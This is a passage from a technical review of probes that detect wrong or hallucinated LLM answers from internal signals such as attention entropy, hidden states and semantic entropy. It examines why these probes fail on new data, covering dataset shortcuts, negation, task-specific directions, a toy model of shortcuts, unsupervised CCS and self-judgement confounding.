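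### Untrained signals from inside the model

Sequence probability uses only the model's output probabilities, but other untrained signals come from deeper in the network. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) used attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A head gives those earlier tokens weights that sum to 1. The method, HeadEntropy, scores how spread out the weights are as 1 minus the sum of their squares. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, and a head that puts all its weight on one token scores 0.

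The score also measures how easily a small change would move the head's weights. Ostmeier and colleagues reasoned that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so wrong answers should tend to come with a wide spread. They tested part of this on five training checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. The spread fell more on questions the model had just learned to answer correctly than on other questions. The average difference was only 0.0035, but it appeared at every stage.

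The main comparison used two probes trained on correctness labels, one on the spread of each head and the other on hidden states. Both had an average AUROC of 0.87 on familiar data. On other datasets, the head-entropy probe fell to 0.74 and the hidden-state probe to 0.62. Averaging the spread over all heads, with no training, also gave 0.74. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.739 for the hidden-state probe on other datasets, which conflicts with the 0.62 in its detailed results and with the large drop it describes.

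Both probes were trained on correctness labels, so the result is not direct evidence about entropy labels. It does suggest that correctness probes do poorly on new data partly because of their input. A probe on hidden states has to learn from examples which of thousands of numbers matter. With head entropy, it is known before training that more spread means a higher chance of error. Under distribution shift, training added almost nothing to that prior knowledge. Ostmeier and colleagues propose training the same features on entropy labels as future work, which would help separate the effect of the input from the effect of the label.

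The untrained average is not reliable on every model. It scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on three Qwen3 models but 0.54 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the entropy of the model's token probabilities reached 0.72.

*Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a second untrained method, which combines three signals. The first relies on the two steps in each layer of a language model, an attention step and then a feed-forward step that transforms the result. It measures whether attention updates in earlier layers point in the same direction as the changes that attention causes in later feed-forward steps. The second signal describes the path that the hidden states take through the layers, and the third is the average probability of the answer's tokens.

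Miao and colleagues compared Circe with two existing probes, ITI and MIND, on answers from Llama3-8B. ITI was trained on true and false answers supplied with the TruthfulQA dataset, and MIND was trained on hallucination labels that its makers built automatically from Wikipedia. On four benchmarks, ITI and MIND had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58, while Circe had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80.

That comparison favours Circe, because Miao and colleagues chose the weights of its three signals using graded answers from a fifth of each benchmark's questions, while the trained probes were not adjusted in this way. But two older scores that use only the path of the hidden states, and need no chosen weights, also beat both probes on every benchmark, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.75. ITI scored at chance on TruthfulQA even though it had been trained on that dataset's questions, apparently because the answers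 it had learned from were not the model's own.

In the same experiments, Miao and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Perplexity then averaged 0.57 to 0.64 across the four subject areas, and on Llama3-8B it was close to chance for reasoning and knowledge questions. The strong results for sequence probability in ProbeDrift may depend on the answers being only a few words long, so that nearly every token affects whether the answer is right.

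### From benchmarks to open-ended text

Srey and colleagues trained correctness probes on seven benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers, then applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. A deployed monitor is likely to face this kind of change. The test data had 500 such subjects and roughly 500 to 1,000 claims in each of nine domains. They compared the probes with methods that need no training, including sequence probability, perplexity and semantic entropy from five samples.

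The benchmark-trained probes were among the strongest methods on average on Qwen-3-8B, but untrained signals were often as good or better on Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. No type of method was consistently best, and several probes performed close to chance in some domains.

The better probes in this test used compact summaries, such as how the model's token probabilities develop across its layers, instead of raw hidden states. In transfers between benchmarks, raw hidden states had lost much of their advantage, while several summaries kept more of their performance. This is consistent with the head-entropy result and again suggests that the probe's input is part of the problem. The test also shows that correctness labels can produce a usable detector for new kinds of text, without labelled examples of that text, when the training data are varied and the input is well chosen.

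### Semantic entropy probes near chance

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared entropy and correctness more directly by using both as training labels. It tested 22 detectors on Llama-3.3-70B across six collections of answers. Semantic entropy probes had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.67, and the paper's own version, which used a small neural network as the probe, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.62. A correctness probe did much better than the semantic entropy probe on two collections, with AUROCs of 0.75 versus 0.52 on TruthfulQA and 0.91 versus 0.67 on HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields. On RAGTruth, where answers should follow supplied documents, both were near chance.

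Each probe was trained and tested on parts of the same collection, so these figures don't show how the probes perform on unfamiliar data. They do conflict with the other 2024 finding, that the two kinds of probe performed about equally on familiar data.

One likely reason is that the experiment seems to have scored answers stored in the collections rather than answers the model wrote. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list a single count of right and wrong answers for each collection, although they tested twelve models that would have made different mistakes. A model's uncertainty about a question doesn't necessarily indicate whether an answer it didn't write is wrong.

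TruthfulQA pairs 817 true answers with 817 false ones. If the researchers measured entropy by sampling answers to each question, both answers in a pair have the same entropy. A probe that predicted entropy perfectly would then give every true answer the same score as its false partner, and its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The semantic entropy probe's AUROC of 0.52 is close to that, and it is little evidence of how the probe would do on the model's own answers.

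The correctness probe may also have relied on the wording of the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that only compares the text of answers. It reached 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four collections that put the answers into the prompt, which supports their main argument that many published results reflect how the datasets were made. But in their results table the baseline also scores 0.77 on HaluBench, which they treat as largely free of the problem. Training on correctness labels can teach a probe to use such wording, while training on entropy labels does not encourage this. The correctness probe's 0.91 is well above the baseline's 0.77, so wording probably doesn't fully explain its score.

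The range given in the paper's text for all methods on RAGTruth is 0.43 to 0.57, but its table includes one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested one correctness probe under shift, their own DRIFT, which uses changes in hidden states between four layers. Over the 30 ways of training on one collection and testing on another, its AUROC averaged 0.50, which is chance level. Some of these transfers were unlikely to succeed because the probe was already near chance on the collection it trained on. The version trained on HaluBench is more informative because it scored 0.80 on HaluBench itself, but it scored only between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five collections. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report no such transfers for semantic entropy probes, so this experiment does not test the central claim from 2024.

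### Probes trained on checked facts

Stronger evidence for correctness labels comes from long factual text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) labelled individual entities in long answers, such as names, by whether the facts supported them. On LongFact++, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers, their probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on a Llama model, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Four of the six researchers who wrote the 2024 paper on semantic entropy probes also moved to factual labels for long text, in *Simple Factuality Probes* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025). Srey and colleagues describe that paper as showing that linear probes on hidden states can effectively detect factual errors in long text.

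For long text, labeling each claim or entity works better than labeling the whole answer. A paragraph may contain nine true statements and one false one, and a single label gives little information about where the error is. Semantic entropy is also harder to use on long answers, because two of them rarely have exactly the same meaning even when both are correct.

The probes' lead of 0.16 or more on LongFact++ was on familiar data, however, because their training data included LongFact++. When Stacey and colleagues applied the released probes for Llama-3.1-8B to their own test sets, the PRR was 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones, compared with 0.51 and 0.04 for semantic entropy. The probes were not robust even though they had trained on about 10,000 examples with detailed labels, far more than the 1,800 in the rest of the benchmark. The test was somewhat unfair to them, because it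 treated each whole answer as a single entity, and AlignScore is a doubtful grader for the long answers.

In the table below, the first two rows compare one training label with another, and the remaining rows compare the correctness probe with an untrained signal.

| Study | Setting | What it compared | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kossen and colleagues | Unseen question sets | Probes trained on entropy or on correctness | Entropy, by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points |
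| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Familiar collections, apparently with stored answers | Probes trained on entropy or on correctness | Correctness on TruthfulQA and HaluBench; neither on RAGTruth |
| Stacey and colleagues | Short answers, unfamiliar data | Correctness probe or sequence probability | Sequence probability |
| Stacey and colleagues | Long answers, unfamiliar data, graded by AlignScore | Correctness probe or sequence probability | Neither was far above chance |
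| Ostmeier and colleagues | Unfamiliar datasets | Hidden-state correctness probe or untrained head entropy | Head entropy, by 0.74 to 0.62 |
| Miao and colleagues | New tasks | Two probes trained on true/false or hallucination labels, or untrained internal scores | Untrained scores |
| Srey and colleagues | Claims in open-ended text | Benchmark-trained correctness probes or untrained signals | Depended on the model and domain |
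| Obeso and colleagues | Long factual text like the training data | Probe trained on checked facts or sampled semantic entropy | Checked facts, by 0.87–0.90 to 0.71 |

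## Dataset shortcuts that correctness labels can teach

Kossen and colleagues suggested that correctness probes do badly on new data because they learn shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. If that is the main cause, a developer can help by choosing a label that is only weakly correlated with those features. But scores would also be poor if the model represented correctness differently in each task, leaving no common signal for a probe to find, or if the signal weakened on unusual text. Changing the training label wouldn't necessarily fix either problem.

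### Task type in RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a collection of model responses that people checked against the material supplied in the prompt. It covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from JSON data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hallucination rate depends heavily on the task. For Llama-3-8B, it was 88% for business descriptions, 52% for answers and 22% for summaries.

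A detector can exploit these differences in hallucination rates between tasks without reading the response. If each of the three tasks supplies 100 responses, 162 contain hallucinations and 138 don't. A rule that flags every business description flags 88 of the 162 responses with hallucinations (54%) and leaves 126 of the 138 without them unflagged (91%). For a yes-no rule, AUROC is the average of those two shares, here 0.73. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this rule and report an AUROC of 0.71 in one place and 0.73 in another. By similar arithmetic, ranking all three tasks by their hallucination rates would give about 0.80.

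On Llama-2-7B the rule scored 0.71, and published detectors did little or no better. SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on labelled true and false statements, scored 0.70, and a semantic entropy probe scored 0.71. Two versions of ReDeEP, which tracks how much the model relies on the supplied text versus what it learned in training, scored 0.73 and 0.75. A linear probe on the last layer identified the JSON task perfectly, so the shortcut is easy to find in the hidden states.

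To control for task type, Dubanowska and colleagues scored detectors within each task, where the rule is useless because it gives every response the same score. The AUROCs for Llama-2-7B were:

| Detector | Answers | Business descriptions | Summaries | All tasks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-type rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
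| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Every detector did better on the pooled data than on any single task, because a good and a bad response are easier to rank when they come from different tasks. The linear probe could still partly separate good from bad responses within a task, so the hidden states carry information about hallucinations beyond the task type. But this ability was fragile, since probes trained and tested on a single task scored only 0.56 to 0.60 at the layer that worked best on the pooled data.

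Little of this carried over to new data. A linear probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.51 on SQuAD questions with their passages supplied, compared with 0.69 for a probe trained on SQuAD. The SQuAD probe scored 0.45 on RAGTruth. The other detectors also did little better than chance.

The semantic entropy probe may also have learned the JSON format, if the model's descriptions of a business vary more from sample to sample than its answers to questions. Dubanowska and colleagues took its score of 0.71 from the paper that introduced ReDeEP and give no scores by task, so the match with the rule could be a coincidence. But the probe and the rule also scored similarly on Llama-2-13B (both 0.81) and Llama-3-8B (0.70 for the probe and 0.73 for the rule), which makes coincidence less likely. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's near-chance result on RAGTruth isn't directly comparable, because it came from a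 different model and apparently from stored answers.

### Negated statements

Another shortcut appeared in early work on true and false statements. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that their probe, SAPLMA, recognised true statements on topics outside its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for LLaMA-30B and found that they handled new topics fairly well but did much worse on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When statements of scientific fact were negated, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.41 at the last layer and from about 0.82 to 0.37 at two slightly earlier layers. About half the statements were true, so guessing would score roughly 0.5.

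A probe that had lost the signal would score about 0.5, so the lower scores suggest that the probes relied on a feature that goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The association between "earth", "orbit" and "sun" would behave this way, since it is equally strong with or without "doesn't". Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 0.53 and 0.60.

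The hidden states seem to encode whether negated statements are true. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states for negated statements, and these separated true from false as well as probes for the original statements did. The earlier probes, trained on plain statements, hadn't learned to use this information.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) showed that the problem can depend on the layer. They trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on these statements. On statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked nearly every false statement above the true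 ones. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds.

To explain the change, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions in the hidden states: a stable one, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain a negation, and one along which negation swaps the sides of true and false statements. At layer 7, the stable direction accounted for about 10% of the variation related to truth and the other for about 38%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in deeper layers the stable direction accounted for more. A developer who tested only statements without negation would have seen near-perfect scores at both layer 6 and layer 20.

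Using deeper layers doesn't always solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even though they read layers 52, 56 and the last layer of a 60-layer model. Compared with Poulis and colleagues, whose probes succeeded, Levinstein and Herrmann used an older model, small neural networks as probes and more varied statements. Any of these differences might explain the different results.

### Different directions for different tasks

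Moving from trivia to arithmetic is a bigger change than adding negation. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) tested how well probes transfer among ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The probes read hidden states at the tokens that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, which worked better than reading the last token. Most probes scored above 0.5 on other datasets, but they rarely beat an untrained baseline, the lowest raw score the model gave to any answer token. The main exceptions were pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which both require recalling facts.

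Even those results may overstate how well the probes transfer. Because a probe's signal sometimes reversed between datasets, Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7. Under this rule no score can fall below 0.5, so scores above 0.5 are weak evidence of transfer. A deployed monitor would not benefit from a reversed signal, since nobody would know it had reversed.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric reason for poor transfer. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. They trained correctness probes on seven datasets, using a language model to grade the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5, but the TriviaQA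 and NQ probes had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions generally lost less performance in transfer (correlation 0.59). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even lower similarities, mostly below 0.17, between the directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA on five models.

Low similarity doesn't prove that two probes use different information. Suppose two entries of the hidden state always equal each other. One probe might put all its weight on the first entry and another might put the same weight on the second. The probes would make identical predictions even though their directions were perpendicular. The same objection applies to a second test, in which Azizian and colleagues limited each probe to a few entries and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different ones.

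Their experiments with mixed training data are stronger evidence. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They also combined the six single-task probes in a weighted sum, choosing the weights with labelled examples from the seventh dataset, but even the best sum did worse than the probe trained on that dataset. A classifier with 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe.

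This is hard to explain by shortcuts alone. If all seven datasets shared a strong signal of correctness, training on six of them should have favoured it over features that worked in only one or two. Either the shared signal is weak or the model represents correctness differently in different tasks. Plots of the hidden states fit this account, with separate clusters for most tasks and only a secondary split between right and wrong answers. But a probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the single-task probes, so one linear probe can serve several kinds of task if its training data include them.

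A stricter threshold doesn't restore a probe's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones on a new task. Azizian and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from labelled examples, to keep the share of wrong answers that passed as correct below 30% on a new task. The most cautious version passed 9% of wrong answers on average, but only 24% of correct ones.

Even tasks that use the same facts can need different directions. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on them. The model can check two cities without keeping count, so it may use a different process for five. The five-city statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues couldn't rule out that length caused part of the drop.

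The prompt affects the direction too. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those without it. Such prompts also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without such a prompt but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with one. A developer who changes the prompt after training a probe may therefore need to retrain the probe.

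### Changes of wording

When a fixed probe fails on altered text, the signal may have moved or disappeared. To tell which, Haller and colleagues trained and tested new probes on each altered version of a dataset. If the signal had only moved, the new probes should have detected it. They negated statements, added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish.

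On simple true and false statements, probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Scores fell as changes to the text raised its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to the model. The decline appeared on all four datasets and in most of the ten models. It was about as steep for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. For the same rise in perplexity, translation lowered scores more than the other changes did. Part of the loss from typing errors is expected because enough of them can hide what a statement means, but this explanation doesn't apply to changes of word order.

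This result limits what any choice of label can achieve, because better correctness labels will not help if the hidden states no longer separate true from false. Self-judgement also got worse as perplexity rose, and on the simple statements it got worse faster than the probes did. Larger Llama models gave slightly more robust verdicts, although the probes declined most steeply on the largest one.

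Haller and colleagues didn't measure semantic entropy, which might be more robust. A model that can't interpret a garbled question may give inconsistent answers, and high entropy would then be an appropriate warning.

### A toy model of a shortcut

These experiments don't show how unreliable a shortcut must become before an internal label is the better choice. A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate that threshold.

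Suppose the hidden states carry two quantities: u, the model's uncertainty, and z, a feature of the format, such as whether the question asks for a name or a date. They are independent, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data, an answer is more likely to be correct the higher the value of

s = −u + cz,

where c is the strength of the format's effect. In use, the effect has a different strength, c′, and correctness follows

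s′ = −u + c′z.

With plenty of clean examples, a correctness probe learns the weights −1 and c, so its output follows s. An uncertainty probe learns u alone, and the developer reverses its sign to predict correctness. How well each probe works in use depends on its correlation with s′. Because u and z are independent with variance 1, the covariance of s and s′ is 1 + cc′, and their variances are 1 + c² and 1 + c′². The correlations are therefore

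- correctness probe: (1 + cc′) / √((1 + c²)(1 + c′²))
- uncertainty probe: 1 / √(1 + c′²)

For c = 1, the results are:

| Format's effect in use | Correctness probe: correlation (AUROC) | Uncertainty probe: correlation (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training (c′ = 1) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.71 (0.83) |
| Weaker (c′ = 0.41) | 0.92 (0.95) | 0.92 (0.95) |
| None (c′ = 0) | 0.71 (0.83) | 1.00 (1.00) |
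| Reversed (c′ = −1) | 0.00 (0.50) | 0.71 (0.83) |

The AUROCs assume that u and z follow normal distributions and that an answer is correct whenever s′ is above 0. A correlation of r then gives an AUROC of 0.5 + (2/π) arcsin(r/√2).

The uncertainty probe wins when 1 + cc′ is less than √(1 + c²). For positive c, this means

c′ < (√(1 + c²) − 1) / c.

With c = 1, the threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The internal label is therefore better once the format feature loses more than about 59% of its strength, even if the feature doesn't vanish or reverse. The threshold is 0.24 for a weaker shortcut with c = 0.5 (a loss of about 53%) and 0.62 for a stronger one with c = 2 (a loss of about 69%).

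The negation results resemble the last row of the table, but with a larger c. If the format's effect reverses from c to −c, the correctness probe's correlation is (1 − c²) / (1 + c²), which is −0.8 for c = 3. A probe that relies mostly on such a feature will be systematically wrong, as the early-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues were.

The model also shows why mixed training data might help. If the format's effect is 1 in one training set and −1 in another of equal size, the fitted weight on z averages to about 0, and the correctness probe gives the same ranking as the uncertainty probe.

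The toy model doesn't easily reproduce the 2024 results of Kossen and colleagues, however. They found that probes trained on the two labels did about equally well on familiar data, whereas with c = 1 the correctness probe would be 17 AUROC points ahead. Setting c = 0.3 cuts that lead to under 3 points, close to what they found. But then, if the format feature stops mattering on new data, the correctness probe falls less than 3 points behind. Even if the feature reverses completely, to c′ = −0.3, the probe falls only 7 points behind, slightly less than the gaps they found for short answers. These figures are rough because real probes are far less accurate than those in the model, but they suggest that shortcuts weren't the only cause. Noisy grades or too few training examples could have hidden a natural advantage of the correctness probe on familiar data.

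### When uncertainty depends on the format

The uncertainty probe avoids the shortcut in this model only because u and z are independent. In practice, a question's format can affect how much the sampled answers vary, as with the yes-no questions in BioASQ. Suppose the measured uncertainty is u + kz, with k negative if the format makes answers more consistent. The uncertainty probe then learns the weights 1 and k, and its correlation with s′, after the change of sign, is

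(1 − kc′) / √((1 + k²)(1 + c′²)).

If k = −c, this equals the correctness probe's correlation, so the internal label loses its advantage. With c = 1, k = −0.5 and an effect that reverses in use (c′ = −1), the correlation is 0.32, compared with 0 for the correctness probe and 0.71 for a probe for u alone. A developer can check for this before training any probe by comparing the average entropy across formats and tasks.

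The model also assumes that the hidden states carry uncertainty along the same direction in every task. Azizian and colleagues cast doubt on the equivalent assumption for correctness, but they didn't test entropy probes. The 2024 results suggest that the direction of uncertainty is fairly stable across question-answering sets. But those sets were probably an easy test, because Azizian and colleagues found that correctness probes also transferred among sets that test factual recall, including TriviaQA and NQ, but not to or from the mathematics sets. A harder test would train an entropy probe on trivia and evaluate it on arithmetic.

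### Training without labels

Avoiding correctness labels altogether doesn't remove the problem either. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without any labels. It relies on a logical property of truth: if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong. The method has three steps:

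1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Collect the hidden states, and subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version and the average of all the "No" versions from each "No" version. This removes the general difference between the two words.
3. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

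The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. The loss is 0.25 if the probe gives 0.5 to both versions, and 0 if it gives 1 to one and 0 to the other.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS's formula is symmetrical, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

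Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-no feature of the questions can minimise this formula. For example, suppose some questions contain "Banana" and the rest contain "Shed". A probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question with "Banana", and the reverse to every question with "Shed". Its loss would be 0 even though it ignores the answers.

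The proof shows only that such a probe is possible, so the researchers tested what the method finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran them through Chinchilla-70B, a language model from DeepMind. CCS usually identified whether a review was positive with the original prompts, but its accuracy fell to chance with the added words. Many of the 50 training runs instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly. Two other label-free methods, which look for the largest difference or for two clusters in the hidden states, also detected the added words.

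A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the researchers added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented what Alice believed, because checking whether the word she used matched the proposed answer would have given the same result.

In these experiments, a logistic regression trained with correct labels still worked well, because the added words were random and didn't help predict the label. External labels therefore protect against distractions unrelated to them, but they teach a shortcut when a feature correlates with the label, as the JSON format does in RAGTruth.

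A semantic entropy probe also has a definite target, so a random word shouldn't affect it unless the word changes how much the answers vary. But the probe can still learn features that raise entropy without making errors more likely. For example, a request to name a French river has many right answers, so a model that knows them all could have high entropy.

### Control tasks and text-only baselines

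A probe can score highly by learning arbitrary patterns, whether or not the hidden states represent the property being tested. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that identify parts of speech. A researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might become an adjective wherever it occurs, and trains a second probe on these labels. The second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy minus the second's, and a low value means that the first might also have relied on memorisation.

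Random labels don't always isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 94% on part-of-speech labels and 74% on random labels. The gap between these scores, called selectivity, was the smallest of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method was the most selective. Because of this conflict, the paper questions the assumption that the model's representations contain no information about the random labels. If the hidden states preserve which word is present, a probe can use them to learn a random label for each word.

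Randomising the labels while keeping a suspected shortcut is more useful for an internal monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will lead to a right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could predict success to some extent from position alone. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the effect of position and removes any other link between states and labels. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels exceeded the control by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on the other, so they had learned more than position.

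The same control would work for RAGTruth. A developer would shuffle the labels within each task, so that 88% of the business descriptions were still labelled as hallucinations but the label no longer depended on a description's content. With the Llama-3-8B rates and equal numbers of examples from each task, a control probe could score about 0.80 by recognising the task. A real probe's score of 0.80 on the pooled data would therefore not show that it could find hallucinations within a task. For an entropy probe, the developer would shuffle the entropy labels within tasks and score both the real and control probes on errors.

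A text-only baseline, like the one Hussain and Kantarcioglu built, ignores the hidden states. The developer can start with simple features such as task, question type and answer length. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules based on such features. If a rule does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states add anything. Baselines that use the full text are harder to interpret, because a strong language model may detect a false answer using facts learned in training rather than a shortcut in the dataset.

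Both checks work only for features that vary in the data. Poulis and colleagues trained their early-layer probes on plain statements with no negations to expose the problem, so the probes could have passed tests for topic and length.

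## When the model's own judgement and the facts disagree

The shortcuts in RAGTruth and BioASQ are specific to those datasets, so a developer can weaken them by mixing the training data. Mixing won't remove the correlation between correctness and the model's own judgement of its answer, because that correlation holds in nearly every dataset. A probe trained on correctness labels could learn to detect this judgement, and it would score well wherever the model judges its answers accurately. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested for this using answers on which the model's judgement and the facts disagree.

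### Four groups of answers

After a model had answered a question, Lu asked it in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct, allowing only "Yes" or "No". The model endorses an answer if it gives "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7, and rejects it if the probability is at most 0.3. Lu dropped the answers in between. Crossing the verdict with the facts gives four groups:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
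|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A: endorsed truth | B: rejected truth |
| Answer is wrong | C: endorsed error | D: rejected error |

Suppose a probe gives higher scores to answers that look correct. Whether it has learned to detect correctness or self-judgement, it should rank endorsed truths above rejected errors, so a developer can't use those two groups to determine which it has learned. Comparing rejected truths with endorsed errors does distinguish them, because a correctness probe ranks the rejected truths higher and a self-judgement probe does the reverse. Comparing endorsed truths with endorsed errors is less decisive, since a chance-level score could come from either a pure self-judgement probe or a correctness probe that works badly.

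### Three directions from group averages

Lu built linear probes by subtracting group averages. Let A, B, C and D stand for the average hidden state in each group. The three directions are

- mixed: A − D
- self-judgement: ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]
- correctness: ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

The self-judgement direction is the difference between endorsed and rejected answers with the facts held fixed, and the correctness direction is the difference between right and wrong answers with the verdict held fixed. Adding them cancels B and C and leaves ½(2A − 2D) = A − D, which is the mixed direction. The ordinary contrast between clearly right and clearly wrong answers is therefore always the sum of a self-judgement part and a correctness part.

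The sizes of the self-judgement and correctness parts, and the angle between them, determine which part sets the order of the conflict cases. Suppose a hidden state has two entries. Endorsement adds 3 to the first entry and rejection subtracts 3. A right answer adds 1 to both entries and a wrong answer subtracts 1 from both. The group averages are A = (4, 1) for endorsed right answers, B = (−2, 1) for rejected right answers, C = (2, −1) for endorsed wrong answers and D = (−4, −1) for rejected wrong answers. The self-judgement direction is (6, 0), the correctness direction is (2, 2), and their sum (8, 2) equals A − D.

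The mixed direction gives rejected truths a score of −14 and endorsed errors a score of 14, so it follows the verdict. The correctness direction also follows the verdict in this example, with scores of 10 for endorsed truths, 2 for endorsed errors, −2 for rejected truths and −10 for rejected errors. Truths score higher than errors with the same verdict, but endorsed errors still score higher than rejected truths because correctness changes the first entry, which also carries the verdict. If correctness changed only the second entry, the correctness direction would score rejected truths above endorsed errors.

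A developer could easily miss this. If the model endorses 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, the correctness direction in the example has an AUROC of 0.96 on all answers and 0 on the conflict cases.

### Models, questions and selection

Lu tested four instruction-tuned models on two sets of questions: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The first set had 5,549 mathematics problems with numeric answers, after Lu removed those that a small model solved on all eight attempts and those that led to the longest solutions. The second had 17,856 questions about which actor played a given character in a film.

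Each model answered every question eight times. Lu kept the questions that drew at least one right and one wrong answer, picked one of each at random, and kept only the pairs where the model gave a confident verdict on both answers. This left between 362 and 2,780 pairs for each combination of model and subject, with 249 to 2,146 conflict cases. Lu took the hidden state at the last token of the answer, which came before the request for a verdict, and averaged results over layers from 40% to 80% of the way through the network.

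The models made different errors when assessing their own mathematics answers. In this sample, Qwen2.5-7B marked 75% of its wrong answers as correct and 7% of its right answers as wrong. Qwen2.5-14B marked only 11% of its wrong answers as correct, but 55% of its right answers as wrong.

### Results of the eight transfers

Lu fitted directions on one subject and applied them to conflict cases from the other. Besides the directions above, there was a simpler one, the average of all right answers minus the average of all wrong answers, which uses correctness labels and no verdicts. It is the closest of the four to an ordinary correctness probe. The AUROCs were:

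| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels only: endorsed errors above rejected truths | Self-judgement direction: endorsed above rejected | Correctness direction: right above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
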